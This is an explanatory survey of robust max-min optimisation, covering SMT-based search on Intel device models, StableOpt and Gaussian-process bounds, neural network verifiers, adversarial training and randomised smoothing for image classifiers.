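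Their procedure also keeps more information from each counterexample. It works with a box of possible x rather than single candidates. It finds a shift under which f fails somewhere in the box, then removes every x where f fails under that shift. On the narrow peak at T = 7.5, a shift of +0.3 leaves only x from 1.45 to 1.95, and a shift of −0.3 leaves only x from 2.05 to 2.55. These intervals do not overlap, so two shifts eliminate the narrow peak without any tolerance. However, each cut requires reasoning about f again, whereas GearSAT only has to store a box.

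### The first Intel experiments

The 2020 paper tested GearSAT on ten data sets from an Intel laboratory, five for transmitters and five for receivers. The output was signal quality, which ranged from 0 to 1. Each network had five to eight inputs and two hidden layers of 14 and 7 ReLUs. The regions allowed 10% around each numerical setting and 5 clock ticks either way for a timing setting. Brauße and colleagues used Z3 for the individual steps because it handles real numbers, whole numbers and categories together.

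They looked for up to 100 solutions for each of the 16 combinations of channel and byte in a device. After finding a solution, the program excludes everything within 2r of it before searching again, so that the regions do not overlap. On the two devices for which the paper gives full results, the search found configurations that guarantee a value of 0.9 for 44 of 64 combinations, and 0.8 or 0.85 for the rest. It did not try to guarantee more than 0.9. Where it stopped at a lower value, it had also proved that no configuration guarantees more than 0.1 above that value, so the result is an ε-solution with a rather large ε of 0.1.

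The searches took between 42 seconds and 7.3 hours, and receivers were much slower than transmitters. One receiver search went through 3,449 counterexamples. A list of solutions is more useful to an engineer than a single one because it may include a setting that suits several bytes. For one receiver, 87 of the 100 regions found for byte 5 also satisfied the requirement for byte 6.

### Adding Bayesian guidance

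The slow part of GearSAT is calling the SMT solver to find points. In 2022, Brauße and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to search for candidates and counterexamples first, and called the solver only when this search failed to find a suitable point. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a wrong proof, since the solver still has to confirm that a region contains no counterexample or that no candidates remain.

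The candidate search needs one adjustment, because Bayesian optimisation would otherwise keep returning to the highest peak. When the optimiser suggests a point whose region contains a known counterexample, the program gives it the counterexample's value instead of the point's own value of f. For instance, once the counterexample at 2.3 is known, the program reports 7 for x = 2 instead of 10. The search's statistical model gradually comes to approximate the worst-case value V, and its suggestions move towards configurations whose neighbours also have high values.

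The 24 runs on Intel's six problems reached these lower bounds. A time in brackets means that the run finished, and every other run stopped at the two-day limit:

| Problem | Solver only | Bayesian counterexamples | Bayesian candidates | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 (2 h 19 min) |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 (7 min) | 1.00 (9 min) |
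| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 (20 min) | 1.00 (18 min) |

The paper's text credits the combined method with a bound of 1 throughout, but its results show 0.95 on two of the problems.

Almost all of the improvement comes from better candidates. Bayesian counterexamples on their own raised the bound on one problem and lowered it on two. Better candidates reduce the number of rounds. On problem 0, the solver alone proposed 1,376 candidates in two days and refuted 1,375 of them. On problem 1, the combined method needed 76 candidates for the entire search, and four passed.

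Bayesian optimisation was nevertheless very good at finding counterexamples. In the runs that used it for this purpose, it stopped without finding one 23 times, and each time the solver then proved that none existed. But 23 cases from six small networks are weak grounds for skipping the proof, even when an engineer needs only a quick check, because only the proof guarantees that there is no counterexample.

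The statistical model also takes computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of points it is fitted to. On problem 0, the combined method spent about 25 of its 48 hours generating Bayesian suggestions for candidates. Brauße and colleagues suggest restarting the model from time to time, and add that the points to keep would need to be chosen carefully.

### What the proof covers

The solver proves a statement about the network, and the 2020 experiments tested whether the device behaves the same way. For one receiver and one transmitter, the laboratory measured the real output at 100 random points in each region that GearSAT had proved safe on the network. The measured points met the requirement in 790 of 1,600 regions (about half) on the receiver and in 1,106 of 1,463 (about three quarters) on the transmitter. The other regions failed even though Brauße and colleagues had already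 discarded every region that contained a bad sample from the training data.

The regions that passed have some statistical support as well as the proof. If 3% or more of a region were bad, 100 random points would all miss the bad part less than 5% of the time.

SMLP, the tool that grew out of this work, narrows the gap by taking new measurements and retraining the model in a loop. Brauße and colleagues explain in the manual that this is efficient because the model only has to match the system where it affects the answer. Users can also give the new measurements extra weight in training. The loop stops when the measurements confirm the value the solver proved.

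The manual also describes how to look for device failures that do not appear in the model. If the solver proves the requirement y ≥ 3 for the model, the device might still violate it. The engineer can tighten the requirement to y ≥ 3.01 or shrink the region, so that the model yields near-failures, and then try those settings on the device. A failure there shows that the device violates the requirement. Otherwise, the new measurements are added to the training data. Because this search tests only selected settings, finding no failure does not prove that the device is safe.

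### Which problems avoid the search

For some formulas, convex duality removes the "for all" altogether. Suppose that the objective is linear, say 3x₁ + 5x₂, and that each coefficient may be off by up to 0.5. The worst case is

3x₁ + 5x₂ − 0.5(|x₁| + |x₂|).

The value is at least T for all errors exactly when this expression is at least T, and linear programming can maximise T. If the pair of errors must lie in a Euclidean ball of radius 0.5, the last term becomes 0.5√(x₁² + x₂²), and the problem is still convex.

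The same works for any set of errors that a list of linear inequalities describes. Write the errors as u, the inequalities as Du ≤ d, and the objective as (a + Pu)·x. By linear programming duality, the objective is at least T for every permitted u exactly when there are weights λ ≥ 0 with

Dᵀλ = −Pᵀx and a·x − d·λ ≥ T.

The condition "for all u" has become "there is a λ", so a solver can search for x and λ together. The weights in Lee and Lee's optimality theorem serve a similar purpose. Solvers routinely handle problems of this kind with thousands of variables.

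If f(x) = a·x and the implementation errors lie in a box of radius r, every configuration loses the same amount, r Σ|aᵢ|, unless its region crosses the edge of the domain. The ranking of configurations does not change, so the nominal optimum is also the robust one, and the errors matter only through the constraints.

If f is concave, V is concave too, because the minimum of concave functions is concave. Every local maximum of V is therefore a global one. A concave f also attains its minimum over a box at a corner, so five settings require checking 32 points for each x. Twenty settings require about a million, and the inner minimisation becomes the hard part. The easiest case is an objective that is concave in the configuration and convex in the uncertain quantity. Standard convex methods can then solve the two levels together, and under mild conditions swapping the max and min does not change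 the value.

Neither the two-peak function nor a typical neural network belongs to any of these classes. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition is a general method of eliminating quantifiers for polynomials, but Kong and colleagues note that its running time is doubly exponential, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially. It also cannot handle functions such as sine. For ReLU networks, Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking a single region is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Searching over x adds to the difficulty. The Intel problems are manageable because engineers first select the few inputs that matter most.

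### Faster checks of a single region

The second step of GearSAT checks whether a network's output can fall below T somewhere in a box of inputs. Specialised programs have become much better at this than general SMT solvers, and many of them work by passing bounds through the network layer by layer. For the broad peak, |x − 7| can be written as ReLU(x − 7) + ReLU(7 − x). When x is between 6.7 and 7.3, each ReLU lies between 0 and 0.3, so their sum is at most 0.6 and f is at least 7.4. This bound is correct but too weak to prove that f is at least 7.5.

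One remedy is to split the region at x = 7. In each half one of the ReLUs is 0, and the bound improves to 7.7. Another is to use linear bounds instead of constants. With z = x − 7, the first ReLU is at most (z + 0.3)/2 and the second is at most (−z + 0.3)/2. The z terms cancel in the sum, which is therefore at most 0.3, so f is at least 7.7 without any splitting. The leading verifiers combine both methods and run them on graphics processors to handle many pieces of the region in parallel.

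*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest comparison of such programs. The organisers gave 13 tools a series of networks, each with a property to prove or refute within a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds and splitting as described above, came first. It accepts convolutional networks, Transformers and smooth functions such as sigmoids, a much wider range than the small ReLU networks of the Intel experiments.

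Most dedicated verifiers give up some exactness for speed. They use floating-point numbers, whose rounding errors can add up, whereas SMT solvers can calculate with exact fractions, as Brauße and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper on SMLP. Inexact results have also caused trouble in the competition. In earlier years, the judges accepted counterexamples that broke the property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input of a counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted region. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still received its points, but the result no longer counted against a tool that had proved the property. For max-min design with ε = 0.05, testing a slightly higher T than the one reported easily compensates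 for an error of this size.

A faster check of each region would not by itself have solved the Intel problems. In the six runs that used only the SMT solver, the solver spent about 57% of its time on counterexamples and almost all of the rest on finding candidates. In the version that used Bayesian optimisation to speed up the search for counterexamples, finding candidates took most of the time. On problem 0, that version spent 105,000 seconds finding candidates and about 900 checking them.

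A verifier could in principle also find candidates, since this too is a question about a network's output. But the search covers all of X except thousands of excluded boxes, while a typical competition problem concerns one small region around a given input. Proving that no candidate is left is harder still, because the verifier has to cover everything outside those boxes. In 2024, Brauße and colleagues were working on adding dedicated verifiers to SMLP so that users could choose between exactness and scale.

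## Searching for a robust configuration without a proof

An SMT solver needs f as a formula. If a laboratory test or a large physics simulation computes f, the search for a robust configuration can use only the values at the points tested.

### Moving away from the worst neighbours

Bertsimas and colleagues designed their 2010 method for simulations that return the value and the slope of f at any chosen point. For an objective to be maximised, the search starts from a random configuration x and repeats four steps:

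1. Follow f downhill from several points in the region of x, to find neighbours where f is low.
2. Keep the worst of these neighbours, using a threshold that the program adjusts as it goes.
3. Find a direction that leads away from all of them at once.
4. Move in that direction just far enough to leave them all outside the region.

The search stops when step 3 fails.

Moving away from the single worst neighbour may not help. Suppose x has two settings and r = 0.3, with bad neighbours at (0.3, 0) and (−0.15, 0.26) relative to x. Moving directly away from the first, in the direction (−1, 0), brings x closer to the second. Moving in the direction (−0.5, −0.87) takes it away from both.

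Hughes and colleagues write step 3 as a small optimisation problem. Let hᵢ be the displacement from x to the i-th bad neighbour, and let w be a direction of length at most 1. The program minimises b subject to w·hᵢ ≤ b for every i. If the lowest possible b is clearly negative, w points away from every bad neighbour. Otherwise, the bad neighbours surround x and no small move takes x away from all of them. The problem is convex, and solving it requires no new evaluations of f.

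Bertsimas and colleagues tested the method on the two-variable polynomial whose nominal and robust optima lie far apart. They also applied it to an electromagnetic scattering problem with 100 design variables. Starting from an already optimised design, the search found one with a significantly lower worst-case cost and kept the nominal performance.

On the two-peak function, such a search can stop at the peak with the lower worst-case value. With r = 0.3 and a start at x = 2.5, the worst neighbour is the bottom of the valley, at about 2.64, so the search moves left and climbs to the narrow peak at x = 2. There the worst neighbours are 1.7 and 2.3, one on each side, and no direction leads away from both, so the search stops with a worst-case value of 7. From any start to the right of the valley, it ends at x = 7. About 26% of uniformly random starts lead to the narrow peak, so three independent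 starts all lead there less than 2% of the time. Restarting therefore works well here, but only because there are two peaks and the better one attracts most starts.

The search returns a local optimum without either of the bounds that define an ε-solution. It gives no upper bound on the best worst-case value because it has not examined distant configurations. It also gives no lower bound on V(x), because following f downhill from a few points can end in a shallow local minimum and miss a deeper one, in which case the lowest value found is higher than V(x).

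*ARRTOC* (Ahmed, del Rio-Chanona and Mercangöz, 2023) extended the method to chemical plants, where controllers try to hold temperatures and flows at chosen values (set-points) despite disturbances. Controllers must react quickly, with little time for calculation, so *ARRTOC* puts the robust search in the slower program that chooses the set-points. The constraints must hold throughout the region. Each set-point has its own radius rᵢ, so the region is the ellipsoid Σ(uᵢ/rᵢ)² ≤ 1, where uᵢ is the error in set-point i. A single ball would need the largest of these radii and would protect against errors that never occur. The radii were set partly by simulating the controllers. In some of the case studies, objectives such as profit improved by as much as 50% compared with set-points chosen without regard to the controllers.

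### Searching the gaps between bad points

Hughes and colleagues built a global search on the idea of avoiding bad points. It uses the best worst-case value found so far as a threshold and treats every tested point at or below it as bad. A configuration within r of a bad point cannot improve on the threshold, so the next candidate is the centre of the largest ball that contains no bad points. The search ends when no such ball has a radius above r.

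GearSAT excludes configurations by the same rule, and here too y* cannot exceed the threshold once no candidates remain. This upper bound is valid if the simulation is exact and the program has found the largest ball. GearSAT doesn't give a guaranteed lower bound, because it estimates its candidate's worst-case value from random neighbours.

The search tests up to 100 neighbours of each candidate and stops at the first one that is worse than the threshold. Most candidates fail early, which saves evaluations for exploring elsewhere. In one run on the polynomial, the search ended after fewer than 1,000 of the 10,000 permitted evaluations. Hughes and colleagues compared it with a restarted version of the local search and with particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidates moves towards the best points found. They used eight test functions with between 2 and 100 variables and ran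 each method 50 times. Their search did considerably better, especially on the larger problems.

A hundred random neighbours are a poor guide to the worst case when there are many settings. In the earlier example with 20 settings, the worst corner of the box lowers the value by 6, but the worst of 100 random points lowers it by only about 4. The shortfall is larger in a Euclidean ball with 100 settings, where, if f falls steadily in one direction, the worst of 100 points drawn uniformly shows only about a quarter of the largest fall. All the methods in the comparison used the same sampling, so it does not obviously favour one of them, but the worst-case value reported for the answer can be much too high.

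### Gaussian processes and confidence bounds

Ten thousand evaluations are out of the question if each one is a laboratory test, and the results of such tests also contain noise. Hughes and colleagues expect methods that fit a statistical model to need fewer evaluations than their own when there are few settings. The usual model is a Gaussian process. It treats the values of f at any set of points as jointly normally distributed, and a function called the kernel gives the correlation between the values at two points. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

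k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2l²)),

where the length-scale l determines how quickly the correlation fades with distance.

Suppose f has been rescaled so that, before any measurement, the model predicts 0 everywhere with a standard deviation of 1. Let l = 1 and let the noise have a standard deviation σ of 0.1. If one test gives the value 2, the model then predicts 1.98 at the tested point, with a standard deviation of 0.1. At a distance of 1 the correlation is 0.61, and the model predicts 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Far away it still predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

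With t measurements the prediction μ and its standard deviation s are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y and s(x)² = 1 − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x).

In these formulas, y is the list of measured values, K contains the kernel values for every pair of tested points, k(x) contains the kernel values between x and each tested point, and I is the identity matrix. The upper confidence bound is μ(x) + √β·s(x) and the lower one is μ(x) − √β·s(x), so a larger β sets the bounds further apart. With √β = 2, the bounds at a distance of 1 in the example are −0.4 and 2.8.

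### Why ordinary search settles on the narrow peak

GP-UCB, a standard method of Bayesian optimisation, always tests the point with the highest upper bound. Suppose that after some measurements of the two-peak function the model gives these bounds:

| Point | True f | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 7 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| 2.3 | 7 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 6.7 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
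| 7 | 8 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| 7.3 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 8.6 |

GP-UCB tests x = 2 again. The result is close to 10, and the upper bound there stays above all the others, so the method keeps testing x = 2. This is right for ordinary optimisation, since no other point can reach 10. But these tests give almost no information about the values at x = 1.7 and x = 2.3, which determine the worst-case value of x = 2.

### StableOpt

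Bogunovic and colleagues changed both the choice of configuration and the choice of test point. Their algorithm, StableOpt, works as follows in each round:

1. For every configuration, find the lowest upper bound in its region. Choose the configuration x̃ for which this is highest.
2. In the region of x̃, find the point with the lowest lower bound.
3. Measure f at that point and update the model.

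For simplicity, the region around each peak consists of only three points. The lowest upper bound is 9.0 around x = 2 and 8.3 around x = 7, so StableOpt chooses x = 2. It then tests x = 2.3, which has the lowest lower bound in that region, 5.5. The result is about 7, which might reduce the upper bound there to 7.2. In the next round, x = 7 would then have the higher score, 8.3 against 7.2, so StableOpt would move to the broad peak and test x = 7.3.

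Step 1 uses the upper bounds so that a promising region remains a candidate until measurements rule it out. Step 2 uses the lower bounds so that the method tests the neighbour whose value could be lowest. A simpler method would keep step 1 but measure x̃ itself. In the example, it would test x = 2, which would give almost no new information about x = 2.3, and it could choose x = 2 repeatedly.

At the end, StableOpt recommends the x̃ whose region had the highest smallest lower bound. Step 1 is also a max-min problem, but for a function that is quick to compute, and Bogunovic and colleagues suggest solving it with the local search of Bertsimas and colleagues. This search may miss the best x̃, and the guarantee below assumes that step 1 finds it.

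### How many measurements are enough

The guarantee follows from the confidence bounds. If they are all correct, y* is at most the highest score in step 1, which is at most the upper bound at the tested point. The worst-case value of x̃ is at least the lower bound at the tested point, because step 2 picked the lowest lower bound. The regret y* − V(x̃) is therefore at most the width of the confidence interval at the point StableOpt is about to test. In the first round of the example, this width is 9.0 − 5.5 = 3.5, while the true regret of x = 2 is 0.7. Each test narrows the intervals around it, so the widths cannot all stay large.

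The theorem states how fast they must shrink. With probability at least 1 − ξ, the recommended configuration has a regret of at most η once

T/(β_T γ_T) ≥ C₁/η².

The symbols have these meanings:

- T is the number of measurements.
- γ_T is the maximum information gain, a limit on how much T measurements can reveal about f. It is the largest value of ½ log det(I + σ⁻²K) for any T test points.
- β_T sets the width of the confidence intervals and equals (B + σ√(2(γ_{T−1} + log(e/ξ))))².
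- B is an assumed limit on the norm of f that belongs to the kernel. The norm is larger for functions that are taller or vary more sharply than the kernel expects.
- C₁ equals 8/log(1 + σ⁻²).

With σ = 0.1, C₁ is about 1.7, so the theorem requires T to be at least 693 times β_Tγ_T for a regret of 0.05. Even with B = 1, that is more than 4,500 measurements. Bogunovic and colleagues call the theoretical β overly conservative and use √β = 2 in their experiments, which have 100 or 120 rounds. The theorem explains why the method works in the long run, but it does not certify the answers in those experiments.

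### What no search can avoid

Some of these measurements are unavoidable. Bogunovic and colleagues consider functions that are almost flat except for one narrow valley of depth 2η. Any configuration within r of the valley has a poor worst-case value, and a search can find the valley only by measuring in it. For the squared exponential kernel with d settings, they prove that every algorithm needs at least on the order of (σ²/η²)(log(B/η))^(d/2) measurements for some function. StableOpt needs at most on the order of (1/η²)(log(1/η))^(2d), apart from smaller logarithmic factors.

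Both bounds grow as 1/η², so they nearly match when d is small and fixed. The powers of the logarithm matter more as settings are added. With B = 1 and η = 0.01, the logarithm is 4.6 and, ignoring constants, the upper bound is 10 times the lower one for a single setting and about 9 billion times for 10 settings.

The bounds are further apart for the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions and has a smoothness parameter ν. Cai and Scarlett (2021), in *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, list a sharper upper bound than the 2018 one, but it covers only d < 2ν. For ν = 5/2, the exponents of 1/η are as follows:

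| Number of settings | No algorithm can do better than | StableOpt needs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 18 |

With four settings, halving η multiplies the lower bound by 12 and the upper bound by 262,144. With five or more settings, there is no upper bound of this kind. Nobody has shown whether the algorithm or its analysis causes the gap.

Cai and Scarlett mainly improve the lower bound. A blind guess often succeeds on the flat function with one valley. With one setting between 0 and 1 and r = 0.1, at most a fifth of the configurations can be perturbed into the valley, so a guess is good at least 80% of the time. The 2018 lower bound therefore applied only to algorithms that must succeed with a probability very close to 1.

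With the new functions, a search can't succeed by guessing. Every configuration has a point of value −2η in its region, except in one narrow strip, where the worst-case value is 0. In some versions, a thin spike down to −4η lies inside the strip and makes the whole strip the worst choice. A search has to return a point in the strip if there is no spike and a point outside it if there is one. It can tell the two cases apart only by measuring at the spike, which may be in any of M places, and distinguishing a spike from noise takes about σ²/η² measurements at each place. The lower bound now holds for any required success probability above 2/3, and it grows with log(1/ξ) as the permitted failure probability ξ shrinks.

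### Experiments

Bogunovic and colleagues compared StableOpt with GP-UCB and three adaptations of it. The first scores regions as StableOpt does but measures x̃ itself, the second tests like GP-UCB but recommends like StableOpt, and the third tests at random.

The researchers tested each method on the polynomial with 10 random starting points, 100 rounds and noise of 0.1, and averaged the results over 100 runs. StableOpt had the lowest regret by a clear margin. In the later rounds the other methods reported points close to the nominal optimum, whose regret is 18. For all the methods, the researchers fitted the kernel in advance to 500 values of the function, which a real user might not have.

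The second test used 2,024 measurements of chlorophyll in Lake Zürich. The task was to find a rectangular stretch of water where the concentration is high throughout. The method that combines GP-UCB's rule for choosing test points with StableOpt's rule for recommending a stretch did best in the early rounds, but by the end of 120 rounds only StableOpt reported a near-optimal stretch. The methods searched a Gaussian process fitted to the measurements, so the model assumptions may have suited this test better than they would suit a real lake.

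The third test tuned a robot's two position coordinates and how long it pushes an object, so that the object would end up close to both of two possible targets. Over 30 pairs of targets and 100 rounds, StableOpt did noticeably better except at the very start. In the film problem, where each configuration's region is a group of films, StableOpt was the only one of three methods to find the best group, on average over 500 users.

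For finite groups like these, Wang and Scarlett (2021), in *Max-Min Grouped Bandits*, show why a search should not try to find the worst member of every group. In one example, the members of one group have average scores between 0.8 and 1, and those of the other between 0.00999 and 0.1. Finding the worst member of the second group means telling 0.00999 from 0.01, which takes an enormous number of noisy tests, but a few tests are enough to show that the whole group is inferior. Their algorithm tests all remaining options in turn. It drops an option once that option cannot be the worst in any group, and drops a group once another group is certainly better. Similarly, for the two peaks, a search can reject x = 2 as soon as f(2.3) is known to be below 7.7.

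### Later methods

Robust Entropy Search, by Weichert and colleagues, tests the point expected to reveal most about the robust optimum. It draws a function from the model, finds that function's max-min solution, and calculates how much a test at each point would reduce the uncertainty if that solution were correct. It has no exploration constant to set, whereas StableOpt's results depended on √β. On 50 test functions drawn from a known model, Robust Entropy Search did slightly better than StableOpt, which did better with smaller values of √β. On five standard functions with unknown kernel parameters, Robust Entropy Search did better almost everywhere.

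The comparison is less favourable to StableOpt than it could have been, because the researchers scored it by the point it currently rated most promising, not the one its own rule would recommend. Robust Entropy Search also has no proven regret bound.

Weichert and colleagues applied their method to deep drawing, in which a punch presses sheet metal into a die. They wanted a friction value that makes a simulation agree with experiments at three clamping forces, judged by the worst of the three. Each simulation took about 12 minutes. After 10 rounds their method found a considerably better value than a standard non-robust search, but they did not test StableOpt on this problem.

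Most work from 2025 and 2026 has moved away from the max-min goal. Saday and colleagues and Kinnunen and colleagues instead look for configurations that stay above a threshold. Process engineers, however, have taken up the max-min version. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) recommends StableOpt's approach for production with living cells, where raw materials vary and a recipe can behave differently at a larger scale.

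### When the search misses the worst point

As with the random samples of the scenario approach, the lowest value among tested neighbours can be above V(x) but never below it. Suppose a designer tests x and the points 0.05 and 0.15 to either side of it, although r = 0.3:

| | x = 2 | x = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the five tested values | 8.5 | 7.85 |
| True worst-case value | 7 | 7.7 |
| Overestimate | 1.5 | 0.15 |

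The estimates reverse the ranking, so the designer chooses the narrow peak. Missing the ends of the region by 0.15 produces an error ten times as large on the slope that is ten times as steep. The error therefore favours the fragile configurations that a robust search should reject.

Choosing the five points at random only partly solves the problem. If the designer applies the same five uniformly random shifts to both peaks, the narrow peak looks better whenever all five are smaller than 2/9, which happens about 22% of the time.

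If the slope of f has a known limit, tested values give a lower bound on f over the whole region. Testing the midpoints of five equal intervals that cover the region of x = 2 gives a lowest value of 7.6, at 1.76 and 2.24. Every point in the region is within 0.06 of a tested one, and f changes by at most 10 per unit, so f is at least 7.6 − 0.6 = 7 throughout. With 10 settings, the same spacing in a box requires 5¹⁰ tests, or almost 10 million.

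StableOpt's lower bounds do a similar job with far fewer tests. The uncertainty grows with distance from the tested points, so the bounds at 1.7 and 2.3 would stay well below 8.5 until somebody tested those points. A designer should therefore report the lowest lower bound in the region rather than the lowest value measured.

That bound is reliable only if the kernel suits f. The squared exponential kernel requires an f without corners, so the two-peak function violates the theorem's assumption for every B. The fitted length-scale can also be wrong. Our function has a slope of 1 over about 86% of its domain, and a model fitted mainly to that part would predict gentle slopes around x = 2 as well. Its interval at 2.3 could then be narrow and lie well above the true value of 7.

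Weichert and colleagues mention a check from earlier work, in which one occasionally tests the configuration that currently looks best and compares the result with the prediction. This reveals some bad models but does not correct them. It would also miss the error just described, because the prediction at x = 2 would be right. Tests at x = 1.7 and x = 2.3 would expose that error.

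## Input and weight perturbations in machine learning

Training a neural network means choosing its weights, often billions of numbers, to minimise a loss that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. Setting f to minus the loss turns this into the maximisation problem of the earlier sections. Researchers have added a worst case to training by perturbing either the inputs or the weights, but only perturbing the weights gives the neighbourhood problem. Papers on both use ε or ρ for the radius, which is r here.

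### Perturbed inputs

Image classifiers can fail on images that look identical to ones they classify correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks against such changes. Write w for the weights, a for an image, c for its correct label, δ for a change to the image and ℓ for the loss. Adversarial training then solves

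min over w of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ℓ(w, a + δ, c) ],

where E is the average over images. The inner problem finds the most damaging change to each image, and the outer problem adjusts the weights to reduce the average damage. A common test uses the Chebyshev norm with r = 8/255, so every colour value can change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Mądry and colleagues trace the formula back to Wald, and it does describe a Wald game. The designer picks w, then an opponent picks a change for each image from a set that is the same for every w. The regions are centred on images, which the designer did not choose, and the weights stay exactly as chosen. Adversarial training therefore offers no protection for the neighbours of w, and rounding a network's weights may remove its resistance to altered images. In the neighbourhood problem, the set does depend on the decision, because moving x moves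 the points that the system can reach. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Processing and Learning*, define a robust decision in a way that covers both cases.

The inner problem is hard, so training uses an approximate attack. The simplest one moves every colour value by r in whichever direction raises the loss. A stronger one takes many small steps and returns to the permitted box whenever a step goes outside. Mądry and colleagues restarted the stronger attack from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they could not exclude isolated points with a far higher loss.

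Their network classified 46% of attacked images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports that the most robust network in a public ranking has since reached 75.28% under a combination of four attacks. The same network classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary network. The 98 robust networks in that part of the ranking are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture.

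### Attacks and verifiers

A successful attack is a counterexample, so it proves that the worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss it found. A failed attack proves nothing, because a stronger one might succeed. A verifier works from the other side and proves that the worst-case loss is no higher than some bound. For the share of images that a network classifies correctly throughout their regions, this gives

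certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report all three kinds of accuracy for small networks on CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255. They used the verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting.

| Network | Unaltered images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
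| Adversarially trained | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Trained for certification | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The first network has a higher upper bound on robust accuracy than the second, but its provable accuracy is only about 0%. That figure is rough, because it rests on the verifier failing to prove any of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds. If a quarter of all images were provable in that time, ten failures in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. The first network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere up to 41.99%. The second network's lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, but its accuracy on unaltered images is 20 points lower.

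The second network has the same architecture and learned from the first by minimising a weighted sum of two terms. One term penalises differences between the new network's output on an attacked image and the first network's output on the original. The other penalises an upper bound on the loss, computed by passing intervals through the layers, as in the crude calculation that gave 7.4 instead of 7.7 for the broad peak. This favours weights for which even crude intervals give a useful bound.

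Better training of this kind has gained little at r = 8/255. For ordinary ReLU networks, the methods Melis and colleagues compare all certify between 35.25% and 35.84%, and plain interval training reaches 35.28%. Changing the architecture helps more. SORTNET certifies 40.39%. It limits how steep the network can be, so that no output changes by more than the largest change in any colour value. If the correct class leads by more than 2r, no permitted change can overturn the answer, so a subtraction is enough to certify it. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls networks with such limits the unquestioned state of the art at this radius. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales the approach to a billion weights and certifies 8% more than earlier work on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, at a Euclidean radius of 1.

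The best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is about 75%, and the best certified accuracy is about 40%. These figures come from networks that differ greatly in size and training, so the gap does not show how many uncertified images an attacker could exploit. The gap narrows at smaller radii. At r = 2/255, the network that Melis and colleagues trained for certification has 68.39% accuracy under attack and 65.08% certified accuracy.

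Certified accuracy provides only the lower bound needed to establish an ε-solution. It guarantees a minimum accuracy under perturbation for the trained weights, but nobody has a useful proof that other weights could not do better.

### A certificate from an average

Verifiers struggle with large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all, by changing what counts as its answer. The user adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, repeats this many times, and takes the class that the network returns most often. Suppose this class has probability p, and p is above 1/2. The most common answer is then the same for every image within a Euclidean distance of

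R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud by d. The probability of the original answer, initially p, falls fastest if all the copies with other answers lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the move. That boundary is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, and the move brings it d/σ standard deviations closer. The probability after the move is therefore at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as d is less than R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

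The two peaks show how loose the result can be. Let the two classes be "f is at least 7.5" and "f is below 7.5", and let σ = 0.25. Around x = 7, about 95% of noisy settings reach 7.5, which certifies a distance of 0.42, although a majority still reaches 7.5 at distances up to almost 0.5. Around x = 2, about 68% reach 7.5, which certifies 0.12, although a majority still does so up to about 0.23. The certified distances are smaller because the formula assumes that all the failures lie on one side, and here they lie on both.

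An average over a region normally gives little information about the worst point in it. Randomised smoothing nevertheless provides a worst-case guarantee, because the guarantee applies to the averaged classifier and Gaussian averaging limits how fast any classifier's probabilities can change with the input. The original network can still fail on particular images within the certified distance.

The user has to estimate p from samples, so the certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 10,000 noisy copies per image, a σ of 0.25 and a confidence of 99.9%, and gives no answer when the lower bound on p is below 1/2. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound is only 0.9993, so the certified distance cannot exceed about 0.8. More noise raises this limit but also makes the image harder to recognise.

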